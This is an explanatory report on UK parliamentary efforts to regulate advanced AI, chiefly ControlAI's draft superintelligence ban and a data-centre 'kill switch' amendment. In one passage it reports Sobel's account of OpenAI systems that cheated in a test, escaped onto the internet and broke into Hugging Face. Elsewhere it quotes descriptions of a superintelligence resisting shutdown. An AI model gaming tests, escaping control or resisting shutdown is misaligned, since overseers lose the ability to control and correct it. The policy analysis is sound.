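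Neither the government nor the Conservative front bench supported a ban in either House, and the Conservatives, as the official opposition, were at least as sceptical of a moratorium as ministers were. The Liberal Democrats were more sympathetic. Victoria Collins, their technology spokesperson in the Commons, asked for an AI bill and an international safety agency based in Britain, and Clement-Jones went further in the Lords.

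The 47 speakers are a poor guide to the views of Parliament as a whole, because they chose to attend and make up only about 3% of MPs and peers. A vote on the policies they discussed would have been more informative, but none of the four debates allowed one. Mohamed's debate took place in Westminster Hall on a motion that the House "has considered AI safety". MPs agreed to it without a vote, and it did not commit them to any policy. The Lords debates were questions for short debate, which have no motion for peers to accept or reject. Two of them took place in Grand Committee, a separate room where peers cannot hold votes. The member who asks the question also has no right of reply, so after Lloyd finished speaking on 29 January, Hunt could not press her on the moratorium, which she had not mentioned.

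## What the proposed ban on superintelligence would do

The peers who called for a ban in January 2026 debated it without a legal text. By May, ControlAI had written one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its 42 clauses would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK, restrict research that might lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting, and that a national law is the first step towards an international agreement.

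### The draft and the Sobel bill

A copy of ControlAI's text dates from 22 May 2026, more than three months before Alex Sobel introduced his bill. The group released a draft to the press on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The May and September texts may differ. In September, Pinsent Masons quoted the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the May copy has "capabilities". Someone may have revised the draft over the summer, or the law firm may have misquoted it.

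It is also unclear whether the Commons has printed any text. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists only a motion on "Artificial superintelligence". The official title, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, leaves out ControlAI's word "Security". But Sobel's bill plainly comes from the draft. Stan quotes its purpose as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", and the May copy begins almost identically. MPs who bring in a Ten Minute Rule bill often leave the text until shortly before second reading, so Sobel could still change clauses that he and ControlAI think need more work.

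### A definition based on power

Under clause 3, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence.

The ban would cover systems based on what they can do, whatever their owners intend. An AI that always obeyed instructions would still be illegal if it had the power to defeat the army. This follows from ControlAI's view that nobody knows how to guarantee obedience.

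The verbs in the definition set quite different thresholds. Neutralising the armed forces would probably take far more than human ability, whereas ordinary criminals manage to get round the police. A specialised hacking program that evaded the police and shut down the power grid might therefore qualify as a superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. The system also doesn't have to act alone. An earlier amendment by Sobel, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, was narrower on this point, because it covered only systems able to "autonomously compromise national security" and also escape human oversight and upset international stability.

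In PoliticsHome, Sobel described how OpenAI's systems, looking for a way to cheat in a test, escaped onto the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the information they needed. On that evidence, those systems would probably not meet the draft's definition, because breaking into one company falls well short of serious damage to national security. But they would clearly have one of the skills that the draft treats as a warning sign.

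A ban could instead define superintelligence by comparison with people, as in the Google DeepMind scale that Lord Tarassenko recommended to peers. Researchers can test a model's performance against human experts much more easily than its ability to defeat an army. But a system could outperform every mathematician without threatening anyone. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders is promoting in the United States combines the two approaches, covering AI with human-level abilities as well as AI able to disempower people, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

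### The precursors

Nobody knows which advance in AI would produce a superintelligence, so a law that applied only to the finished system might apply too late. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty linked to a 2025 book about the danger, gives this uncertainty as the reason for also banning work that materially advances towards superintelligence. ControlAI's draft does the same through what it calls precursors:

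| Precursor | What it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of chips built mainly to speed up AI work | Suppliers keep records and report to the government |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions, and improving a skill on purpose is a crime |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | A crime to pursue |

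Clause 5 defines the four skills. Hacking is the ability to break into computer systems. Manipulation is the ability to persuade or deceive people into actions that could foreseeably cause serious harm, including a psychotic condition or lasting social isolation. The clause exempts speech and other expression that human rights law protects. The financial skill is the ability to obtain or control enough money, credit or income to buy services, staff or equipment. The last skill is the ability to design, make or procure dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

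An AI has one of these skills only if it can use that skill "independently", so a system that needs a person to direct the important steps does not qualify. Clause 5 disregards help that people give at the system's direction, as well as involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", so a system still qualifies if it only needs somebody to lend it a bank account.

Automated AI research means having AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI, such as choosing hypotheses, designing training methods or running experiments. Clause 6 applies when the systems act with "material autonomy", which means that they decide or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage.

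### The offences

Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. The clause makes this offence much wider by counting automated AI research and activities designed to improve one of the four skills as facilitation. An engineer who deliberately trained a model to hack better could be guilty of the most serious offence in the draft without wanting to build a superintelligence.

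Good motives would not be a defence under the ban, nor would following a voluntary safety code or showing that the work was a sideline to other research. ControlAI presumably excluded these defences because every leading AI company says its work will benefit people, and most have safety policies.

Recklessness is also an offence. The prosecution must show that the work carried a substantial risk of producing or facilitating a superintelligence, and that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Under Clause 8, the court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work was materially connected with a significant improvement in one of the four skills. Under the same clause, breaking the official safety rules in a way connected with that risk is enough to show recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Defence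 lawyers would probably challenge both presumptions under the right to a fair trial, given the possible sentence.

Deploying or operating a superintelligence is an offence under clause 9 if done intentionally. Clause 14 makes automated AI research a separate offence.

Staff could be convicted as well as companies. Clause 22 treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities contributing to it, as having committed it. To escape conviction, a junior engineer would have to prove that they did not mean to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

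### Registers and precautions

Clauses 12 and 13 would affect far more organisations than the criminal ban. The Home Secretary, whom the draft puts in charge, could designate companies that supply compute, starting with those that have a large share of the British market. Each designated company would have to record who its customers are, how much compute they use and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It would also have to send the government regular reports on its capacity and largest users. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using its chips to commit an offence.

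These duties resemble the checks banks make on customers to detect money laundering. The government could learn from them that one company was assembling enough chips to train a very powerful model, which would be useful to know even if superintelligence proves impossible. Customers who build ordinary products would lose some commercial privacy, although clause 12 limits use of the information to functions and investigations under the act.

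Under Clause 13, the Home Secretary must set precautions that AI developers have to take to avoid significantly improving the four skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, for instance, and make sure that training does not reward a model for hacking or manipulation. They would also have to manage harmless abilities that tend to carry over into dangerous ones. Programming is an example, because a model that is better at finding mistakes in code will usually be better at exploiting them.

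Labour's 2024 promise covered a handful of companies, but clause 13 has no minimum size for a developer or a model. It would apply to a university team building a small medical chatbot as well as to a frontier laboratory. The clause also requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, so the Home Secretary could ask almost nothing of the university.

The draft leaves out two measures that ControlAI supports in *The Direct Institutional Plan*: licences for advanced AI development, and a requirement to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. A company that followed the precautions and avoided the banned work could release a new frontier model without anyone's approval. Someone who signed the campaign statement because they wanted compulsory testing before release would not get it from this draft.

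### Penalties and the largest fine

An individual convicted of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence could go to prison for life. The same maximum would apply to automated AI research. The judge would set the sentence, taking into account the person's role and seniority and whether they tried to prevent the danger. Sanders' bill has a lower maximum of 20 years for individuals but a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

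ControlAI's draft sets the maximum fine for a company at £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. These are the same figures as in the Online Safety Act. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion, the calculation is:

- 10% of £50 billion is £5 billion, far above £18 million, so the maximum fine is £5 billion.
- If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. Average daily turnover is about £137 million, so the extra fine is up to £6.8 million a day, or £2.5 billion over a full year.

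Clause 10 complicates this by treating a continuing offence as a new offence each day. A prosecutor might argue that each day therefore carries its own £5 billion maximum, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the much smaller daily fine in clause 17 with no purpose.

The £18 million figure matters for any company with a turnover below £180 million. An AI start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, so £18 million might not deter it, but the prison sentences and the loss of its work might. On conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of models, code and equipment used to develop a superintelligence, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. Clause 17 has no exception for equipment that belongs to somebody else, and many laboratories rent their computers.

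The draft also doesn't explain how to calculate turnover for a corporate group. A small British subsidiary might have little income of its own. ControlAI could answer that clause 38 also reaches a parent company that directs or materially influences the work in Britain, so prosecutors could charge the parent and base the fine on its turnover.

### Inspections and orders to stop

Inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable time, examine records and require a company to let them test any AI system. They would not need a warrant, but could not enter private homes. They could also stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, presumably so that it could not train its next model to pass them. AISI has no such right of access today.

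The Home Secretary could then use either of two orders to stop a company's work. To issue a suspension notice, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the work would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. An emergency direction under clause 29 is available even without a breach, when one of the four skills in a company's AI has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security. It lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

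The power to issue suspension notices requires suspicion of wrongdoing but, oddly, has weaker safeguards than the power to issue emergency directions. A suspension notice has no maximum length. The clause on emergency directions requires the minister to consider whether a milder measure would do, but clause 26, which covers suspension notices, does not. A company could not appeal against either order and would have to seek judicial review, in which judges normally ask whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. The drafters would probably answer that a dangerous model could escape or spread during a long appeal. That risk justifies making an order take effect immediately, but a tribunal could still hear an appeal afterwards.

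Disobeying an inspector or an order carries up to two years in prison. Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, and AISI would be the obvious choice.

### The duty to seek a treaty

Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence everywhere, restricts its precursors and provides for inspections to check that countries comply. The government would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and involve the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would also have to report to Parliament each year and set out its negotiating aims in the first report.

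No law can make other countries sign a ban, so a minister could meet the duty to negotiate one by hosting meetings that achieved nothing. The duty would still be a substantial change, because clause 35 would make ministers report what they had done to negotiate a ban.

Clause 34 also requires plans for responding if someone, in Britain or abroad, builds a superintelligence despite the ban. Ministers would have to rehearse the plans every six months, with roles for the armed forces, intelligence services and police. By the draft's definition, a superintelligence may be able to defeat these authorities, so the plans would be more useful at the earlier stage the clause also covers, when a system's skills are approaching a dangerous level and an order to stop could still work.

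### A London laboratory and a foreign one

Suppose a laboratory in London uses AI agents to improve its next model. Staff set the general goal on Monday and read the results on Friday. In between, the agents choose which training methods to try, write the code, run the experiments and use the results to decide what to try next.

This is automated AI research under clause 6, because the agents choose the methods and nobody approves them before each stage. The laboratory arranged the work deliberately, so it has committed the offence in clause 14, and also the one in clause 7, which counts such research as facilitating superintelligence. This is true even though the model was meant for medical research. The managers could face life imprisonment, and the company a fine of up to 10% of turnover, even though the model might be far too weak to threaten the police.

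The laboratory could make the work lawful by having a researcher approve the agents' plans before each important stage. But clause 6 doesn't define a "material stage" or require the researcher to understand the plan, so someone who clicked "approve" on 200 experiments in an hour might satisfy it. Under clause 5, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count, and the drafters could use the same words in clause 6. A stricter rule would slow the work more, which ControlAI would probably regard as an advantage.

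If a company did the same work in California, with its staff, computers and managers all there, it would commit no offence, because clause 38 covers only activities in the UK. It could also sell the resulting model to British customers, unless the model was itself a superintelligence, which nobody may deploy or operate in the UK. The Home Secretary might be able to use an emergency direction to stop a British company from operating the model, but could not stop the Californian company from developing it.

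The ban is harder to apply to work split between countries. Clause 38 treats an activity as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. Renting servers in another country would therefore not protect a laboratory whose researchers remained in London. If only the managers were in London, prosecutors could argue that choosing the projects was a substantial organisational step, but the company would reply that the clause on directing work refers to work carried out in the UK. Google DeepMind would need an answer before almost any other developer, because its headquarters are in London and its parent company is in California.

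The ban could push research abroad without making it any safer. Sobel accepts that his bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, and argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If so, Britain would give up little by not building one. But it would also give up ordinary AI research covered by the precursor offences, and would still face the danger from a system built in California. The domestic ban would help stop a superintelligence being built in London, but most of its value therefore depends on an international agreement.

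### Applying the definition before a superintelligence exists

A court could probably not say with confidence whether a planned system would meet clause 3, and expert witnesses would disagree about it. Prosecutors must normally prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt, and here they would have to show that a machine nobody had built was designed to have the power to defeat the state's authorities.

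The exception would be a company that announced it was building superintelligence and described what it expected the system to do, since its own documents could prove intent. But lawyers would quickly advise companies to use another term, and "superintelligence" in an advertisement would not necessarily mean a system that could overpower the army.

ControlAI can reply that criminal law often intervenes before harm occurs. For example, preparing a terrorist attack is a crime even if nobody carries it out. That comparison supports having an offence of preparation, but a jury knows what a bomb is and can recognise the ingredients, whereas no one yet knows enough about superintelligence to do the same.

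The restrictions on precursors would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence itself. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury only that the developer had deliberately made a model much better at hacking or let it do AI research without approval, not that the model was close to superintelligence. Experts can test whether a model has become much better at hacking, and a laboratory's records should show whether it did unapproved research. In practice, nearly every prosecution would probably concern precursors, and clause 3 would mainly serve to explain why Parliament had restricted them.

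This makes it more serious that clauses 7 and 8, which carry a possible life sentence, don't define a "material" improvement. Clause 13 defines it as one that a qualified expert would consider a meaningful increase in the system's ability, but only for that clause. Clauses 7 and 8 also set no minimum level of skill. Improving a system from very bad at hacking to mediocre could be a meaningful increase, though it would bring nobody noticeably closer to superintelligence.

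### What AI companies already do

The draft would prohibit some work that frontier developers are doing now. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, has said that Anthropic and OpenAI are building AIs that improve other AIs, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. How much of this work would be illegal in London depends on how often people approve the agents' plans in advance, because checking the results afterwards would not be enough.

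ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists automated AI research and hacking among the things governments should prohibit. An AI that improves AI could speed up progress until people no longer had time to test each new system, so ControlAI wants to stop the process before that happens.

*A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan that Miotti co-wrote, also included a rule against AIs improving other AIs. In an online discussion of that plan, a reader objected that the rule addressed few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The reply was that the rule covered only systems that developers produce through mathematical optimisation, such as neural networks, and not code that people write by hand. The bill has a similar limit, because clause 2 defines AI as software that adapts in ways its developers have not fully specified. The bill therefore exempts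 many ordinary programming tools but still covers the coding agents that AI companies increasingly depend on.

The skills are defined even more broadly. An agent that runs an online shop and pays its suppliers might have the financial skill, since clause 5 sets no minimum sum. Taken literally, the clause on dangerous technology could cover an AI that designs delivery vans by itself, because a van is a vehicle capable of causing physical harm. A court would probably exclude the van designer because the clause requires the technology to present a substantial risk to public safety. But the online shop agent is harder to exclude, and a developer shouldn't have to depend on a judge's common sense when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

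Defensive security work is the most awkward case. Security companies train AI to break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses and fix them. The clients' permission might take this work outside the ban, because the draft describes the hacking skill in terms of "unauthorised" access, but a model that can break in with permission can usually do so without it. The draft has no exemption for security research. It also binds the Crown without exemption, so it could prohibit the intelligence services' own work on autonomous hacking tools.

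Sobel argues that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", which is a reason to bar the state from building one but not to make it give up a hacking tool that stays under human control. ControlAI could allow such work under licence, but every exemption would give developers another way to disguise banned research.

### How much is left to regulations

Nine of the 42 clauses let the Home Secretary make regulations, the detailed rules that ministers issue under an act. Some of the missing details are important:

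| Subject | What the draft settles | What it leaves to the Home Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | It must be a regulated resource | The description of what is covered |
| Dangerous skills | Four skills and their definitions | When to put them into effect, and any additions |
| Automated AI research | A detailed definition | When to put it into effect, and any additions |
| Precautions | Data filtering, training methods and related skills | The actual rules and any test scores |
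| Fine for breaking the precautions | A choice between a fixed sum and a share of turnover | Both figures |
| Protection for whistle-blowers | Confidential channels and some immunity | The conditions for immunity |

The skills and automated research become precursors in law only when the Home Secretary specifies them in regulations. The draft says the minister "must" do so but sets no deadline, although it allows six months for the rules on whistle-blowers. If Parliament passed the text unchanged, the act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the precursor offences would have nothing to apply to until the regulations were made. Until then, the ban would rest on clause 3, the part courts would find hardest to apply. Campaigners could ask a judge to order a reluctant minister to act, but a deadline in the bill would be simpler.

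Parliament would have limited influence over the details. Most of the regulations would follow the negative procedure, which means they become law unless either House votes to reject them. Only a few would need a vote of approval, including those that add to the list of dangerous skills or remove a supplier from the compute register. The regulations setting out the precautions that every AI developer must follow would not need one.

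The Home Secretary must publish an assessment before setting the precautions. It must explain what dangers they address, how each precaution is supposed to help, and why they do not restrict more than necessary. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. Few laws require a minister to explain regulations in such detail, and the assessment would give MPs, peers and companies something specific to challenge.

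AI changes much faster than Parliament can pass acts, so using regulations has a practical advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a treaty with numerical limits on the computation used to train a model, enforced by tracking chips. ControlAI could combine the two methods by putting an initial limit in the bill and letting ministers lower it by regulation as training becomes more efficient.

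### Errors in the text

At least seven references in the May copy point to the wrong place. The most obvious is in clause 20, which sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7). But 13(7) requires the Home Secretary to review the precautionary assessment. The offence of ignoring the precautions is in 13(9), so read literally, the fine does not apply to it. The drafters may have inserted two paragraphs into clause 13 and forgotten to update clause 20.

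Clause 6 has a similar fault with a larger effect. One paragraph appears as 6(1)(c) when it should almost certainly be 6(2), so every later paragraph is numbered one too low. As a result, the rule that both Houses must approve new "accelerants" refers to itself instead of the power to create them. New accelerants would fall under the negative procedure, and a minister could create an offence carrying life imprisonment without a vote in either House.

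Clause 24 contains a different mistake. It gives whistle-blowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who reported an illegal project after working on it might still face prosecution for the most serious offences, defeating the clause's purpose. Clause 23, on self-reporting, could reduce the engineer's liability, but the Home Secretary would have to write those rules too.

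Judges can correct an obvious slip in an act, though they are more cautious when the correction would help to convict someone. Having the drafters make the corrections would be much safer, and most would take minutes. ControlAI may have made them before September. If not, a committee of MPs could make them, provided the bill reached that stage.

The typing errors show that nobody had given the May text the final check a bill needs before it becomes law. They have little bearing on whether a ban is a good idea, and it would be unfair to expect a campaign group to match the government's specialist drafters. If ministers took up the proposal, those drafters would probably rewrite it anyway. Their harder work would be on questions of substance, such as how to distinguish a laboratory's routine use of AI agents from research that deserves a life sentence.

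## Bills, amendments and votes on advanced AI

Before Sobel's bill, Lord Holmes, also a backbencher, introduced two versions of a general AI bill. MPs and peers have also tried to add AI clauses to a government bill on cyber-security. None of these proposals has become law. In October 2026 the government proposed its own AI clause for the cyber-security bill, and that clause has the best chance of becoming law.

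### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The bill covered AI in general and did not ban superintelligence. Its main proposal was an AI authority. According to Hansard's *Second Reading*, he told peers on 22 March 2024 that the authority would not be a "huge, cumbersome regulator". It would check whether existing regulators and laws could cope with AI and identify the gaps.

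The other clauses would put principles from the Conservative government's white paper into law and provide for regulatory sandboxes. Businesses would have to make someone responsible for using AI safely and without bias, and label goods and services that involved it. Anyone using third-party data or intellectual property would have to report this to the authority. Ministers could later create offences by regulation.

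As Holmes describes them, the clauses include no duty to test frontier models and no power to stop their development. The authority would probably have identified frontier developers as a gap in regulation, since no existing regulator oversees model training, but Parliament would then have needed to pass another law to deal with them.

The first peers to speak after Holmes supported him. A Conservative colleague wanted to keep the search for gaps even if the rest of the bill failed, because he had searched the government's AI papers for a list of regulators and their responsibilities and found none. Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, liked the bill's simplicity and suggested self-regulation under an independent regulator. The government preferred to leave AI to individual regulators, with a small unit in DSIT to coordinate them. But the Conservative peer reminded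 the House that ministers themselves had written that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured".

Westminster Brief records that the Lords dispensed with the bill's committee stage on 24 April, which happens when nobody has proposed amendments. Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024) reports that on 10 May Holmes thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for supporting all the bill's principles. Twelve days later Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill lapsed before MPs could debate it.

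The bill might well have failed anyway, because bills from the Lords join the back of the queue in the Commons. But it had passed the Lords in less than six months, and the party about to take office supported it in principle.

Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's page for the new version lists no stage after its first reading that day, and the bill lapsed when the session closed almost 14 months later. Ministers gave no public reason for not finding time for a second reading. The simplest explanation is that they didn't have to, since government whips arrange the business of the Lords and the government was by then relying on existing regulators. In June 2026 Holmes made his case in a short debate instead.

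### The Sobel bill after its introduction

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel spoke after an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on Israel and online safety, according to UK Parliament's list of the day's business. In his speech, quoted by Pinsent Masons, he said that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI. If it were developed in Britain, he said, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and resist attempts to shut it down.

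He presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty and told colleagues, "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. That was a sensible way to appeal to Conservative MPs, few of whom have supported ControlAI.

The House must have given him leave, because the bill went forward. Pinsent Masons mentions no opposing speech or vote, so MPs probably agreed without a vote. The press reports don't name the MPs who sponsored the bill with him. On the same day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were open to narrower measures against risks to national security.

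Stan gave the date of second reading as Friday 13 November. Searches of parliamentary websites, republished copies of Hansard and the press found no record of what happened to the bill that day. MPs may have debated it, blocked it or never reached it, or Sobel may have postponed it.

A debate seems the least likely of these, because six days later the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open what he called the first debate on regulating advanced AI ever held in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Second readings take place in that chamber, so if Lake was right, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill. Unless Sobel has withdrawn it, the bill is probably still waiting for a second reading, and he can keep naming new Fridays for it until the session ends.

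Sobel wanted more than publicity. He wrote in July that action in Parliament would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". A bill that isn't debated can do little to force such a reckoning, because no minister has to explain the government's objections in a speech.

### The "kill switch" amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gave supporters of AI regulation a better opportunity. It updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and extends them to data centres. Ministers wanted it to pass and carried it over when the 2024–26 session ended. Parliament's reprinted text is dated 14 May 2026, the day after the King's Speech.

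The Conservative front bench made the first attempt to add AI to the bill. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), Ben Spencer proposed in committee on 5 February that companies reporting a cyber incident should say whether it involved an AI system failing in a way not seen before in their sector, even if they had prevented any damage. Spencer had little faith in AI treaties but evidently saw a use for domestic reporting rules. His amendment refers to "autonomous or adaptive systems". PauseAI UK (2026), which wants to pause frontier AI development, had used almost the same phrase in written evidence on the bill a month earlier, so the group may have suggested the idea.

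Sobel's amendment, new clause 12, went much further. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text. Ministers could take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions were met:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
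2. An AI system had caused or contributed to the problem, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
3. The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. To prepare for an order, data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular exercises. If officials closed a data centre because its operator had ignored these duties, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the decision and award compensation.

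The clause was moderate by the campaign's standards, since it left companies free to develop whatever they liked. It was also weaker than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Under the clause, regulations "may" grant the powers, so ministers could have accepted it and never used it. It also covered only AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Read literally, it left out an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory, one of the situations the campaign fears most.

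The clause mentions superintelligence only at the end, among the subjects of a report that ministers would publish every six months. ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the text, says the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could have been the first law anywhere to do so. That is an exaggeration, because the report would cover a wider class of dangerous AI, "including" systems described as superintelligent, and no power or duty to shut anything down depends on those words.

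Eleven MPs had added their names by 3 June:

- Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby
- Conservative: George Freeman, a former science minister, and Sir Desmond Swayne
- Plaid Cymru: Ben Lake
- Independent: Iqbal Mohamed

The group was cross-party, but ministers had little to fear from it. Three of its seven Labour members (McDonnell, Leishman and Duncan-Jordan) had already lost the party whip for a time after defying the leadership over benefits, so their support was not evidence of wider discontent.

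MPs debated the clause on 16 June together with more than 20 other proposals, on subjects from supermarkets to Chinese-made components. One of these, amendment 6, would have required technical information about AI-related incidents to be sent to AISI within 72 hours. In the transcript republished by Westminster Brief, the speeches before Sobel's were mostly about fraud, foreign suppliers and the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer.

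The House held three votes, with figures given by Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026):

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy on dependence on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| A register of states that threaten UK cyber-security | 151 | 258 |
| No sharing of data with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

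None of these votes was on Sobel's clause, and MPs then passed the whole bill without a vote. Backbenchers often decline to press an amendment they expect to lose, and the Speaker can also decide not to call a vote. The clause would almost certainly have lost, since even the most popular of the three proposals lost by 84 votes, and a heavy defeat would have given ministers a reason to call the matter settled. But a vote would also have made the signatories of the campaign statement choose publicly between their party and a specific legal power. Nothing else has yet required them to do so.

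### The cyber bill in the Lords

Peers addressed AI in more detail. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments up to 26 August, includes one from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates. Their note describes it as a way to find out whether the bill already covered chatbots and AI agents. Another of Kidron's amendments would have let AISI help decide when a small company was dangerous enough to lose its exemption. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital companies that rely on AI to follow AISI's guidance, and Baroness Harding wanted AISI to be able to ask some of them for further reports after an incident.

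Those changes would have given AISI statutory functions for the first time, though none would have let it demand a model from a developer. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, under which regulated AI services would have to be proven unable to carry out cyber-attacks or help anyone else do so. Few frontier developers could prove that today, because a model good at repairing code can usually find ways to attack it.

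Peers also revived the kill switch in early September. One objection, reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), was that British firms depend heavily on foreign technology. A minister could close a data centre in Slough but not one in Virginia. If the dangerous system were running in America, British hospitals and banks could at best disconnect themselves from it. The switch could still be useful if the system were running in Britain.

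On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services from AI. A week later ministers put forward an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related incidents happen and prevent others. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry.

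Smith (2026) describes much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing what is apparently the same amendment. She writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

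The two descriptions are compatible. Investigators may need access to a model to find out why an AI system failed, and ministers usually write such powers broadly and narrow them later. If Smith is right about how far the powers extend, the clause would give the state some of the access to frontier models that Labour seemed to promise in 2024. But the powers would depend on who uses a model, so they might not cover a company training a dangerous system that no essential service had yet adopted. Neither description of the clause includes a ban on superintelligence.

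Smith's main complaint is that Parliament would have too little opportunity to scrutinise the clause. Ministers introduced it late, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. MPs would get another chance when the bill returned to the Commons, but they usually spend only a few hours on changes made by the Lords. Her point is fair, particularly as ministers had promised since January 2025 to consult on AI legislation before introducing it.

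She also warns that regulation could cut Britain off from American models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those figures give her case only modest support, because the EU's rate is just four percentage points higher than Britain's even though its AI law is far stricter.

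Searches found no report of what peers decided on 26 October. The Lords rarely reject a government amendment of this kind, so they probably agreed to it. In mid-November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed model access, compulsory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the things British law lacked, so the clause was not yet filling that gap.

### Votes on superintelligence

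There is no record of either House voting on superintelligence. The three votes on the cyber bill concerned other subjects, and the debates of December 2025 to June 2026 ended without a vote. This conclusion is based on Parliament's pages for the bills, republished transcripts and news coverage up to early December 2026, but not on a complete search of the official voting lists. It remains uncertain whether there was a vote at the second reading listed for 13 November or in Lake's debate on 19 November. Lake wanted ministers to restrict what he called "runaway machine intelligence", but a vote on a motion that day would not have changed the law.

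| Proposal | Moved by | Furthest known point |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority, 2023–24 | Lord Holmes | Third reading in the Lords |
| AI authority, 2025–26 | Lord Holmes | First reading in the Lords |
| Reports of new kinds of AI failure | Ben Spencer | Moved in a Commons committee |
| AI kill switch | Alex Sobel | Debated in the Commons, no vote |
| AI products covered by cyber rules | Baroness Kidron | Tabled for Grand Committee |
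| Ban on superintelligence | Alex Sobel | Listed for second reading in the Commons |
| Powers over AI suppliers | The government | Tabled for report stage in the Lords |

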